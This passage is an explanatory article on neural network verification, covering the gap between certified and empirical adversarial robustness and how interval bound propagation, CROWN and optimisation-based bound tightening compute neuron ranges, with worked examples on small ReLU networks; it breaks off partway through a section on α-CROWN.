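# Layer-wise bound tightening for neural network verification, and the gap between certified and empirical robustness

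## What the gap between certified and empirical robustness is

A neural network that classifies images can assign a different label when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples, and they measure a network's resistance to them in two ways. An attack is a program that tries small changes to a test image until one produces a wrong label or the program gives up. A verifier tries to prove that no change up to a given size can produce a wrong label. On the same network and images, attacks usually fail on more images than verifiers can prove safe, and the difference is the gap between certified and empirical robustness.

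Much of that difference comes from how a verifier estimates the values that neurons inside the network can take.

### Layers and the robustness query

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer turns an input vector x into f(Ax + b), and a network is a chain of layers, each feeding the next. The entries of Ax + b are the pre-activations, one per neuron. Most of the verification literature uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), as the activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the highest score determines the label.

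One of Bollig's example networks has two inputs and three hidden neurons, with pre-activations x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. The output adds the first two ReLU values and subtracts the third, which gives exactly max(x₁, x₂). A second network of the same shape but with less tidy weights returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 92.79 for (4, 93). It seems to approximate the maximum, but a few evaluations can't establish how large its error gets over a whole region of inputs.

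The robustness query is a question about such a region. Take an image x with true label y and a perturbation size ε. The l-infinity ball of radius ε around x contains every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. The network is robust at x if the score of the true class stays above every other score throughout the ball:

min over x′ in the ball of [score of y at x′ − score of k at x′] > 0, for every class k other than y.

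The quantity in brackets is the margin. With ten classes there are nine margins to check, and the image does not count as robust if any check fails.

### Why exact answers are expensive

A ReLU neuron is either active (it passes its value on) or inactive (it outputs zero). If every neuron keeps the same state throughout the ball, the network is a linear function there and a linear program finds the smallest margin quickly. But neurons can change state within the ball. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that a solver that enumerates the states of n ReLU neurons may face 2ⁿ combinations, and proves that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

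The proof by Katz and colleagues turns a logical formula into a ReLU network. Each clause becomes a small group of ReLU nodes that outputs 1 if at least one term of the clause is true and 0 otherwise. A final node adds up these outputs, so with n clauses it reaches n only if some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. Because a network's inputs are real numbers, further ReLU nodes force each input close to 0 or 1. A fast general method for deciding which outputs a ReLU network can reach would therefore also decide quickly whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and nobody knows how to do that quickly in general.

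The other half of the claim, that the problem is no harder than NP, needed a repair. The original argument guesses a violating input and checks it, which leaves open whether that input has a short enough description. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) instead guesses the on or off state of every ReLU, after which only a linear program remains. (Strictly, the NP-complete question is whether a violating input exists. Robustness is the answer "no".)

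Some verification queries can be solved in practice even though the problem is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLU nodes, and found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs.

For each hidden neuron, a verifier computes intermediate bounds, which are a proven lower limit l and upper limit u on the pre-activation over the whole ball. If l is at least zero, the neuron is always active, and if u is at most zero, it is always inactive. In both cases the neuron is stable, and the verifier can treat it as linear. A neuron with l below zero and u above zero is unstable.

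Bollig's maximum network shows the difference at the input (3, 2). With ε = 0.25, the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.5 and 1.5, x₂ stays positive and −x₂ stays negative, so all three neurons are stable and the network returns x₁. With ε = 0.6, the first pre-activation ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, so that neuron is unstable and there are two cases to consider.

Instability in this sense depends on the verifier as well as on the network. Suppose a neuron's true range is 0.1 to 2, but the verifier can prove only −0.5 to 3. The neuron never switches off, yet the verifier has to allow for the possibility. Exact ranges would avoid this, but computing them is as hard as the original problem (Roth, 2021, *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*). Practical verifiers therefore use approximate ranges, which are wider than the true ones but include every reachable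 value.

### Sound, complete and incomplete verifiers

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it settles every query given enough time. Katz and colleagues prove both properties for their solver. It is complete because it can split every undecided ReLU into its two cases until none is left, then solve the linear problem at the end of each branch, although this can take too long to be practical.

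An incomplete verifier avoids most of that work by replacing the exact ReLU with simpler constraints. These allow every input-output pair the real neuron can produce, and usually some it cannot. The smallest margin under these constraints is therefore never above the true smallest margin. If this value is positive, the network is robust at that input. If it is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the input may be vulnerable or the constraints may be too loose.

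Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an example in which they compared two relaxations on a single image of the digit 8. Both relaxations use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation that takes more computation than linear programming. The looser one proved a positive margin against eight of the nine rival digits, but its lower bound on the margin against the digit 2 was −0.0355 (with the sign reversed to match the definition above), so it could not certify the image. The tighter relaxation, which has more constraints, raised that bound to 0.1793 and certified the image, which shows that the first relaxation had failed to certify an image that was robust.

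### An upper and a lower limit

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the network predicts the correct label at every point in the perturbation ball. Nobody can compute it exactly for most networks of useful size, but attacks give an upper bound and verifiers give a lower bound.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at or near the image, moves the pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, pushes the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. If PGD finds a misclassified point, the network is not robust at that image, but if it finds none, a better search might still find one. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) draws the same distinction in its table of definitions, where accuracy under attack means that nobody has found an adversarial example yet, though somebody still might.

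Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after all the attacks tried. It can only be too high. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and a sound verifier proves robust, and it can only be too low:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

The certified-empirical gap is empirical robust accuracy minus certified robust accuracy, for the same network, inputs and ε. These are upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy. Adding an attack can only lower the empirical accuracy, and adding a sound verifier can only raise the certified accuracy, since an input counts as certified if any verifier certifies it.

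### Where the gap comes from

An input lies in the gap if it survives the attacks but the verifier fails to certify it. Inputs that the network misclassifies, with or without an attack, are not in the gap because they lower certified and empirical accuracy equally. A very fragile network can therefore have almost no gap, if the attacks break nearly every input that the verifier fails to certify.

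An input in the gap may be robust, but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it, as with the digit 8. Or the verifier may have run out of time before it could finish the proof. The input may also be vulnerable and the attack too weak to find an adversarial example, which is the only case where the upper limit is too high.

A verifier may fail to certify an image because its relaxation is loose or because it runs out of time, and the two are easy to confuse because tighter methods usually take more computation. In Maleki and Adibi's experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one network's robust accuracy was at most 48%. Their slower verifier alone certified 22% of the images, partly because its solver failed to converge on some of them. Running a faster verifier with a looser relaxation first, and the slower one only on the remaining images, raised the certified share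 to 36% and cut the running time from 156 minutes to 72. At least some of the original shortfall therefore came from computational limits rather than from the theoretical tightness of the relaxation.

Weak attacks are harder to detect, because showing that an attack is weak requires an adversarial example it missed. A complete verifier can find one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes a complete verifier that encodes the state of each undecided ReLU as a binary variable. On every network in the comparison, it found more adversarial examples than PGD and certified more images than the best earlier methods. For two of the networks, it found either a proof or an adversarial example for every test image at every perturbation size tried, which closed a gap that both PGD and the older certificates had contributed to. Later evaluations often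 use AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, so missed adversarial examples may well account for a smaller share of the gap now.

### Gap closure

Gap closure is the increase in certified accuracy from using a tighter verifier, divided by the gap before tightening.

Suppose a test set has 200 images. The network still classifies 120 of them correctly after the attacks, so its empirical robust accuracy is 60%. A verifier certifies 70 images, or 35%, which leaves a gap of 50 images, or 25 percentage points. A tighter verifier that certifies 95 images, 25 more than the first, closes half the gap. The other 80 images don't count toward the gap.

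The same improvement could also be reported as 12.5 percentage points, or as a 36% increase in the number of certified images, so a percentage is not very useful without its denominator. By the definition above, Maleki and Adibi's cascade closed about 54% of the gap, gaining 14 points out of 26.

Gap closure also depends on the attack. If a stronger attack had failed on only 110 images in the example, the gap would have been 40 and the same new verifier would have closed 62.5% of it. Closing the whole gap by certification may be impossible. Suppose 10 of the 50 images in the original gap are vulnerable to an attack nobody has tried. No sound verifier can certify those, so the best possible closure is 80%. A complete verifier would shrink the remainder by finding the missing adversarial examples, which would lower the empirical robustness count.

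### Measuring the gap by radius

Certified accuracy depends on a choice of ε. The alternative is to compute a certified radius for each input, which is the largest perturbation size for which a verifier proves that the network's prediction does not change. Its empirical counterpart is the size of the smallest successful attack found. The true distance to the nearest adversarial example lies between the two.

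In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) find the certified radius by binary search. They pick an ε, compute bounds for every layer from first to last, and check whether the margin stays positive. If it does, they try a larger ε; if not, they try a smaller one. Their method, CROWN, bounds each activation function between two straight lines and propagates these bounds back to the input.

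Their results are dated, but they show how large the gap could be. The table below gives averages for MNIST networks under l-infinity perturbations, where the attack has to push the image into the runner-up class (the one with the second-highest probability). The ratios are calculated by dividing these averages.

| Network | Certified radius (CROWN) | Smallest successful attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
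| 2 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.02467 | 0.0856 | 3.5 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.02114 | 0.1037 | 4.9 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 neurons | 0.00861 | 0.08635 | 10.0 |

Between the two-layer and the four-layer network, the attack distance barely changes, while the certified radius falls by almost two thirds. The table is not quite enough to show that looser bounds in the deeper network explain the whole difference, because exact solvers could not finish on networks of this size and the true distances are unknown. Zhang and colleagues also list a statistical estimate of the true distance, called CLEVER, which is 0.0447 for two layers and 0.0485 for four. The estimate is not a guarantee, but it supports the explanation that the bounds are looser.

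Ratios of this size still occur. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) studies networks that predict a number instead of a class. It compares its certified radii with radii found by PGD and reports an average ratio of 3.4, with most samples between 2 and 5. The average leaves out 18 of the 100 samples because the search reached its upper limit without finding a worst case, so the true average is probably higher.

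A large ratio of radii can occur with a small gap in accuracy, because the gap also depends on ε. Suppose an image's radii equal the two-layer averages in the table. At ε = 0.02 the verifier certifies the image and the attack fails, so the image is not in the gap. At ε = 0.05 the attack still fails but the verifier cannot certify the image, so it is in the gap. At ε = 0.1 the attack succeeds, so the image is no longer in the gap. Gap sizes at different values of ε are therefore not comparable, even on the same network.

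### The names vary

Papers name these quantities inconsistently. Maleki and Adibi use "empirical robust accuracy", later shortened to "robust accuracy", for the share of inputs that a verifier certifies, which is the lower limit. In *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), "robust accuracy" means accuracy under PGD and other attacks, which is the upper limit. That paper also reports a "robust generalization gap", which is the difference in accuracy under attack between training and test data and does not involve a verifier.

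Papers also use different denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) computes empirical robustness over the inputs its classifier gets right before any attack, but certified accuracy over all inputs, and warns the reader about the difference. In the example of 200 images, suppose the network classifies 180 correctly before the attack. Dividing the 120 images that survive the attack by 180 gives 67%, instead of the 60% given by the definition above. The apparent gap grows from 25 points to almost 32, although the network, attack and verifier are the same.

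## How bounds pass through the layers and where they become loose

A verifier computes intermediate bounds from the input forward, because each layer's bounds depend on those of earlier layers. As Roth notes, most certification methods do this in one of two ways. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries one interval per neuron through the network. CROWN carries its straight-line bounds backward to the input. Working through a network with four hidden neurons by hand shows where each method becomes loose.

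### The example network

Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, use a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, one output and no biases. Below, z and p are the pre-activations of the two hidden layers, and a and r are their values after the ReLU:

- Layer 1: z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂
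- Layer 2: p₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂ and p₂ = 2a₁ + a₂
- Output: y = −2r₁ + r₂

The input ball has centre (0, 1) and radius 2, so x₁ lies between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3. At the centre, y is 6. Its true minimum over the ball is −33, at (2, 1.5), and its true maximum is 18 6/7, at (6/7, 3). Marzari and colleagues give the maximum as 18.89, which is slightly too high. If y is a margin, the network is not robust on this ball, so no sound verifier will certify it. The example is still useful because we know the exact minimum and maximum and can measure each method's error against them.

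### Interval bound propagation

An affine layer computes Wx + b. For such a layer it is convenient to describe an interval by its centre and its radius (half its width). If the inputs have centres m and radii ρ, the outputs have

centre = Wm + b and radius = |W|ρ,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. ReLU never decreases, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. These two rules are the whole method. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, put its cost at about two ordinary passes through the network.

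In the example, z₁ has centre 2·0 + 1 = 1 and radius 2·2 + 1·2 = 6, so its interval is [−5, 7]. z₂ has centre 4 and radius 14, so its interval is [−10, 18]. Both intervals are exact, as they always are in the first layer, because the inputs can vary independently. After the ReLU, a₁ lies in [0, 7] and a₂ in [0, 18].

The bounds first become loose at the second layer. IBP computes the upper limit of p₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂ by setting a₁ to 7 and a₂ to 0, which gives 28. But a₁ reaches 7 only at the corner (2, 3), where a₂ is 6 and p₁ is 16. The true maximum of p₁ is 22, at (2, 1.5). The lower limit, −36, is exact. For p₂, the IBP interval is [0, 32], while the true range is [0, 20].

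IBP makes the same error at the output layer. It computes the lower limit of y from r₁ = 28 and r₂ = 0, and the upper limit from r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 32, which gives the interval [−56, 32]. This interval is 88 wide, while the true range is about 52 wide.

All of this excess comes from combining values that no single input produces together. Intervals bound each neuron separately, so they don't capture which values of two neurons occur at the same input. They also lose the link between a single neuron's input and output. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) draws the IBP region for an unstable ReLU as a full rectangle, in which any pre-activation can occur with any output. For p₁, that rectangle has an area of 64 × 28 = 1,792.

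Some of the looseness is easy to avoid. Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction of class scores into the weights of the last layer and bound the margin directly, instead of bounding each score separately and subtracting the intervals. Suppose the true class scores a + 1 and a rival scores a, with a between 0 and 7. The margin is 1 at every input, but separate intervals allow it to be as low as 1 − 7 = −6. Subtracting the weights first cancels the a terms and gives the exact margin of 1.

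This repair doesn't reach the hidden layers, and no network design can fully solve the problem there. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for every network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. The theorem does not establish how many ordinary test images this affects.

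### CROWN and the linear relaxation of ReLU

CROWN keeps more of the link between a neuron's input and its output. For an unstable neuron with intermediate bounds l and u, Zhang and colleagues use the lines

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ [u/(u − l)]z − ul/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins (l, 0) and (u, u). It has slope u/(u − l) and intercept −ul/(u − l), which is positive because l is negative and u is positive. ReLU is convex, so it never rises above this line between l and u. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Any α from 0 to 1 keeps it at or below ReLU, so the choice of α affects how tight the final bound is but not whether it is sound. Stable neurons need no relaxation because ReLU is already linear over their input range.

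The tightest convex region around a single ReLU is the triangle between ReLU and the upper line, with area −lu/2. For p₁, with bounds −36 and 28, the area is 36 × 28/2 = 504, compared with 1,792 for the IBP rectangle. CROWN uses a single lower line, which can't follow the bend in ReLU, so its region is larger than the triangle, with area 896 for p₁ if α = 0.

To find a lower bound on y, the backward pass starts at the output and replaces each ReLU value with its lower line if its coefficient is positive, or its upper line if the coefficient is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. The calculation below uses the IBP intermediate bounds and α = 0.

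1. In y = −2r₁ + r₂, the coefficient of r₁ is negative. The upper line for p₁ has slope 28/64 = 0.4375 and intercept 36 × 28/64 = 15.75. Neuron p₂ is stable, so r₂ = p₂. This gives y ≥ −0.875p₁ + p₂ − 31.5.
2. Substituting p₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂ and p₂ = 2a₁ + a₂ gives y ≥ −1.5a₁ + 2.75a₂ − 31.5.
3. The coefficient of a₁ is negative, so a₁ gets its upper line, (7/12)z₁ + 35/12. The coefficient of a₂ is positive, so a₂ gets its lower line, which is 0. This gives y ≥ −0.875z₁ − 35.875.
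4. Substituting z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ gives y ≥ −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

The expression now depends only on the input. The smallest value of a linear function over an l-infinity ball is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. At the centre, (0, 1), the function equals −36.75. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2.625 and ε is 2, so the lower bound is −36.75 − 5.25 = −42.

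The same method with the choice of lines reversed gives an upper bound of 24.29 on y. This bound shows why CROWN can be tighter than IBP. We have y ≤ p₂ = 2a₁ + a₂, and substituting the upper lines for a₁ and a₂ gives x₁ a coefficient of 2.33 from a₁ and −1.93 from a₂, which nearly cancel. IBP adds their effects instead, because at p₂ it has only separate intervals for a₁ and a₂.

The extra accuracy requires more computation. The lines for a layer depend on l and u, so a verifier needs bounds for all earlier layers before it can start a backward pass. It can take them from IBP, as above, or run a separate backward pass for every hidden neuron. Zhang and colleagues do the latter, and state that the computation is proportional to m²n³ for m layers of n neurons. In this network the separate passes would not help, because with α = 0 the backward pass from p₁ also returns [−36, 28].

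### The lower slope

Zhang and colleagues choose α to minimise the area between the two lines, setting it to 1 if u is at least as large as |l| and to 0 otherwise. Compared with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope, their rule increased the average certified radius under l-infinity perturbations by 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

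The rule gives a poor bound on the example network. Neuron z₂ has bounds −10 and 18, so the rule sets α = 1. Step 3 then has an extra term, 2.75z₂, which reaches −27.5 at the corner (2, −1), although the true value of a₂ there is 0. The lower bound on y falls to −66, which is looser than the IBP bound. An α of about 0.08 would give −40.69. Choosing the smallest area is only a rule of thumb, because the best slope depends on what the later layers do with the neuron's output.

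A verifier can reduce this looseness by computing both the IBP and linear relaxation bounds and keeping the tighter one. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes linear relaxation as an additional box that the verifier intersects with the IBP box. Both boxes contain every reachable value, so their intersection does too. With α = 1, the lower bound would then be −56 instead of −66.

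### Correcting one intermediate bound

The true maximum of p₁ is 22, and the calculation above used 28. Suppose a verifier can prove the value 22, and nothing else changes, including α = 0. The upper line for p₁ now has slope 22/58 ≈ 0.379 and intercept 36 × 22/58 ≈ 13.66. The same steps give:

1. y ≥ −0.759p₁ + p₂ − 27.31
2. y ≥ −1.034a₁ + 2.517a₂ − 27.31
3. y ≥ −0.603z₁ − 30.33
4. y ≥ −1.207x₁ − 0.603x₂ − 30.33

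The minimum over the ball is about −34.55. The lower bound has therefore risen by 7.45, about 83% of the 9-unit gap between −42 and the true minimum of −33. The area of the relaxation triangle for p₁ has fallen by only 21%, from 504 to 36 × 22/2 = 396.

| Method | Lower bound on y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN with p₁ ≤ 28 | −42 | 24.29 |
| CROWN with p₁ ≤ 22 | −34.55 | 24.29 |
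| Exact range | −33 | 18.86 |

An improvement like this can determine whether the verifier certifies an input. If we add a bias of 38 to the output, the true minimum becomes 5 and the network is robust on the ball. With 28 as the limit for p₁, the lower bound is −4 and the verifier can't certify the input, but lowering the limit to 22 raises the bound to 3.45, which is enough to certify it.

IBP puts p₂, the other neuron in the same layer, between 0 and 32, but its true maximum is 20, so the interval is too wide by 12, twice the error in p₁. Correcting it would not improve CROWN's result, because p₂ is stable under both sets of bounds and CROWN treats it as linear either way. The benefit of a tighter interval depends on the method that uses it, since the same correction would lower IBP's upper bound on y from 32 to 20.

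*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018), which presents a different relaxation method, states that the quality of its final bound depends "crucially" on the bounds for intermediate layers. Proving a value such as 22 takes more than interval arithmetic. One option is to solve an optimisation problem for each neuron, as *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) does. Marzari and colleagues instead estimate the ranges in this same network from random samples, which changes the guarantee.

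### Why errors compound with depth

The remaining error in the example, about 1.55, comes entirely from layer 1. If a₁ and a₂ took their exact values instead of their relaxed ones, the minimum in step 2 would be exactly −33. The relaxation allows a₁ = 7 when a₂ = 0, but the true maximum of a₁ there is 5.5. Step 2 multiplies this excess of 1.5 by 1.034, which gives the error of about 1.55.

Before the correction, that coefficient was 1.5, so the same error in layer 1 loosened the final bound by 2.25. The other 6.75 units came from the loose line for p₁. A loose bound in layer 2 therefore loosens the final bound in two ways, through its own line and by giving more weight to the errors from layer 1. The 28 also came from combining a₁ = 7 with a₂ = 0.

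In a deeper network, this continues from layer to layer. The upper line is furthest from ReLU at zero, where the difference is −ul/(u − l). Doubling both l and u doubles this difference, which further widens the bounds on the next layer. Wider intervals are also more likely to include zero, so the method has to relax some neurons that are actually stable. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) lists the same sources of looseness for methods that relax neurons separately: correlations lost within a layer, a further gap at every recursion, and a loss at every unstable neuron.

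IBP's errors can grow quickly even without ReLUs. For example, applying a layer that turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂) twice gives (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true radius of each value doubles over two layers. IBP doubles the radius at each layer, so its radius quadruples over two layers, and after ten layers its interval is 32 times as wide as the true one. CROWN would be exact here at any depth, since it multiplies the layers together before it takes the minimum.

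Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the general formula for networks that consist only of linear layers. With input radius ε, the radii are

- exact: |W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ W⁽¹⁾| ε
- IBP: |W⁽ᴸ⁾| ⋯ |W⁽¹⁾| ε

The exact formula multiplies the matrices first and then takes absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel. IBP prevents this cancellation by taking absolute values before multiplying. In the example network without its ReLUs, x₁ affects p₂ with a weight of 2·2 + 1·(−3) = 1, but IBP uses 4 + 3 = 7.

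The two formulas agree for a two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them contribute with the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that, under this condition and with nonzero weights, the signs in one row and one column of the product matrix determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d matrix are free. They also prove that, in linear networks with random initial weights, the ratio of exact to IBP width falls exponentially with depth and polynomially with the number of neurons per layer. ReLU networks show a similar pattern in their experiments. The result for initial weights need not hold after training, and IBP training in particular raises the ratio considerably.

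Compounding plausibly explains why the deeper MNIST networks in the earlier table have smaller certified radii. But in Tang's analysis, tightness depends on the weights, the layer sizes and the slopes of the relaxation as well as on depth.

### Statistics for finding the loose layers

A certified accuracy figure doesn't show which layer is responsible for the gap. Three statistics give some indication, and a practitioner can compute them for each layer from the intermediate bounds and a set of sampled inputs:

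- Mean interval width is the average of u − l over the neurons in the layer.
- The share of unstable neurons follows from the same bounds.
- The ratio of certified to sampled width is the mean interval width divided by the mean width of the sampled ranges. A sampled range runs from the smallest to the largest pre-activation seen at inputs from the ball.

For the example network the true ranges are available, so the table uses them in place of sampled ranges.

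| Layer | Mean IBP width | Unstable neurons | IBP width divided by true width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 48 | 1 of 2 | 1.23 |
| Output | 88 | not applicable | 1.70 |

Mean interval width shows where the intervals grow, and logging it during training takes little compute. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019) tracks it during IBP training and reports that the hidden-layer intervals did not settle in runs where training was unstable. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis that the share of inputs a verifier fails to certify is highly correlated with these intervals.

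However, an interval can be wide because the bound is loose or because the neuron's value really does vary a lot, and we cannot tell which from the width alone. Width also depends on arbitrary scaling. Multiplying one hidden layer's weights and biases by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but makes that hidden layer's mean width ten times larger. Widths are therefore easier to compare for the same layer before and after tightening than between layers or networks.

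This scaling does not affect the share of unstable neurons. The share measures how many neurons need a relaxation, and how many a complete verifier may have to split into cases, but not how much error each relaxation adds. In the example, three of the four hidden neurons are unstable both before and after correcting p₁, even though the correction removes most of the error. A neuron with bounds −0.01 and 28 counts the same as one with bounds −36 and 28, although their triangles have areas of 0.14 and 504. The share also does not measure how many of the unstable neurons actually change state.

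The ratio of certified to sampled width comes closest to measuring looseness. The true range is at least as wide as the sampled range and at most as wide as the certified interval, so a ratio of 1 proves that the certified bounds for that layer are exact. A large ratio can mean that the bounds are loose, that the samples missed the extremes, or both.

When a neuron has many inputs, random samples nearly always miss its extremes. For example, a first-layer neuron might add up all 784 pixels of an MNIST image with equal weights. If every pixel can move by ε, the sum can move by 784ε, and IBP finds this exactly. But if the pixel changes are drawn uniformly at random, the standard deviation of the sum is only about 16ε, and the largest change among 10,000 samples is typically near 60ε. The ratio of the bound to the largest sampled change is then about 12 or 13, even though the bound is tight.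 IBP is always exact in the first layer, so the ratio there measures only how far sampling falls short, and it gives a rough baseline for interpreting the ratios in later layers. Samples from an attack that pushes each neuron toward its extremes would give a more accurate ratio.

Even exact intervals do not guarantee a tight result, because the relaxation can still combine values that never occur together. In the example, layer 1 has a ratio of 1.00, yet it causes all the error that remains once p₁ has its correct bound.

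## Computing tighter neuron ranges by optimisation

Interval arithmetic gives neuron p₁ in the example network an upper bound of 28, although its true maximum is 22. To prove a tighter upper bound, a verifier has to search over the inputs for the neuron's largest possible value. Optimisation-based bound tightening runs two searches for every hidden neuron, one for the maximum and one for the minimum, and uses the results as the neuron's intermediate bounds.

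### Two optimisation problems per neuron

Write a⁽⁰⁾ for the input, z⁽ⁱ⁾ for the pre-activations of layer i and a⁽ⁱ⁾ for the values after the ReLU. For neuron k in layer t, the two problems are to maximise and to minimise z⁽ᵗ⁾ₖ, subject to

- a⁽⁰⁾ lies in the input ball
- z⁽ⁱ⁾ = W⁽ⁱ⁾a⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾ for every layer i up to t
- a⁽ⁱ⁾ = ReLU(z⁽ⁱ⁾) for every layer i before t.

Everything here is linear except the ReLU. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* models it exactly with a binary variable δ for each unstable neuron and four constraints:

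a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 the constraints force a = z, and with δ = 0 they force a = 0. Because δ must be 0 or 1, the search is a mixed-integer program, which can take exponential time to solve. If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the search becomes a linear program, which is much faster to solve. But the constraints then allow the whole triangle between ReLU and its upper line, so the range can be too wide.

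The constraints use the l and u already found for earlier layers. In the linear version, tighter bounds on one layer shrink the triangles and so tighten the next layer's ranges. In the exact version, tighter bounds make the same answer easier to find, because a stable neuron needs no binary variable. Each neuron that becomes stable halves the worst-case number of on-off combinations.

A small example shows the difference between the two versions. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer have pre-activations z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, both with range [−2, 2]. A neuron in the next layer computes s = a₁ + a₂ − 2.5.

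- Interval arithmetic sets a₁ and a₂ to 2 and gives s ≤ 1.5.
- The linear program uses the upper lines a₁ ≤ (z₁ + 2)/2 and a₂ ≤ (z₂ + 2)/2. Their sum is x₁ + 2, which gives s ≤ 0.5.
- The mixed-integer program gives s ≤ −0.5, which is exact.

Only the mixed-integer program shows that this neuron never switches on.

A layer of 256 neurons requires solving 512 optimisation problems, two per neuron. The first layer requires none, since interval arithmetic is exact there. The ranges depend only on the input ball, so the same ranges can be used for all nine margins of a ten-class query. A new image or a new ε changes the ball, so the ranges must be computed again.

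A verifier can save time by stopping the solver early. If the solver is maximising a pre-activation and its proved upper bound reaches zero, the neuron is inactive and its lower bound is no longer needed. Likewise, if the solver is minimising and its proved lower bound reaches zero, the neuron is active and its upper bound is no longer needed. A time limit also preserves soundness, as long as the verifier uses the bound the solver has proved so far and not the largest value it has found.

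### Solving over windows of layers

The mixed-integer problems grow with depth, because a neuron in layer 6 depends on every unstable neuron in the five layers before it. The rolling-horizon method includes only a window of H layers, ending at the layer being bounded. To bound layer 4 with H = 2, it lets each output of layer 2 take any value in its known range and models layers 3 and 4 exactly. The window then moves forward one layer. Because the method ignores how the values entering the window depend on each other, a shorter window gives looser bounds, but it takes less computation.

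The windows have to run in sequence, but the neurons within a layer don't depend on each other, so their problems can run in parallel. In the experiments, each hidden layer had 256 neurons, and the program used 512 processor threads, two per neuron. Each problem had a 30-second limit, so a layer took at most about a minute.

The test set consisted of MNIST queries from VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. For each of 85 queries, the same mixed-integer solver attempted the final proof using intermediate bounds from different methods, with a total time limit of 20 minutes.

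| Source of the intermediate bounds | Mean unstable neurons | Mean interval width | Queries settled | Mean total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 634 | 2,028 | 37 | 712 s |
| CROWN | 302 | 96.2 | 62 | 349 s |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 53.5 | 61 | 346 s |
| Optimisation over all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | 79 | 202 s |
| Rolling horizon | 102 | 12.4 | 80 | 155 s |

A query counts as settled if the solver either proved robustness or found an adversarial example, so the fourth column isn't certified accuracy. Only the intermediate bounds changed between the rows, though, so the column still shows how much the final proof depends on them.

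The rolling horizon gives slightly narrower intervals than optimisation over all earlier layers, even though the latter uses strictly more information. The 30-second time limit probably explains this, because the larger problems more often ran out of time with only a weaker bound proved. On one network, the later layers took more than four hours without the time limit, and stopping early reduced the number of stable neurons only slightly.

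The window can also be too short. On the same network, H = 2 stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while H = 3 stabilised almost as many as the full problem. With a well-chosen H, the method settled that query within five minutes, which no complete verifier in the competition had done. Under short time limits, though, IBP and CROWN settled more queries because they compute bounds in only a few seconds. The rolling horizon took an average of 90 seconds, using hundreds of threads, before the final proof began.

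### Optimising the slopes with α-CROWN

CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below by a line αz and chooses α to minimise the area of the relaxation. α-CROWN, a 2021 extension, instead optimises every α by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound, or by gradient descent to reduce an upper bound. After each step, it clips each α to [0, 1].

Take the same two first-layer neurons, and a next-layer neuron d = a₁ − a₂. An upper bound on d needs the upper line for a₁ and the lower line αz₂ for a₂:

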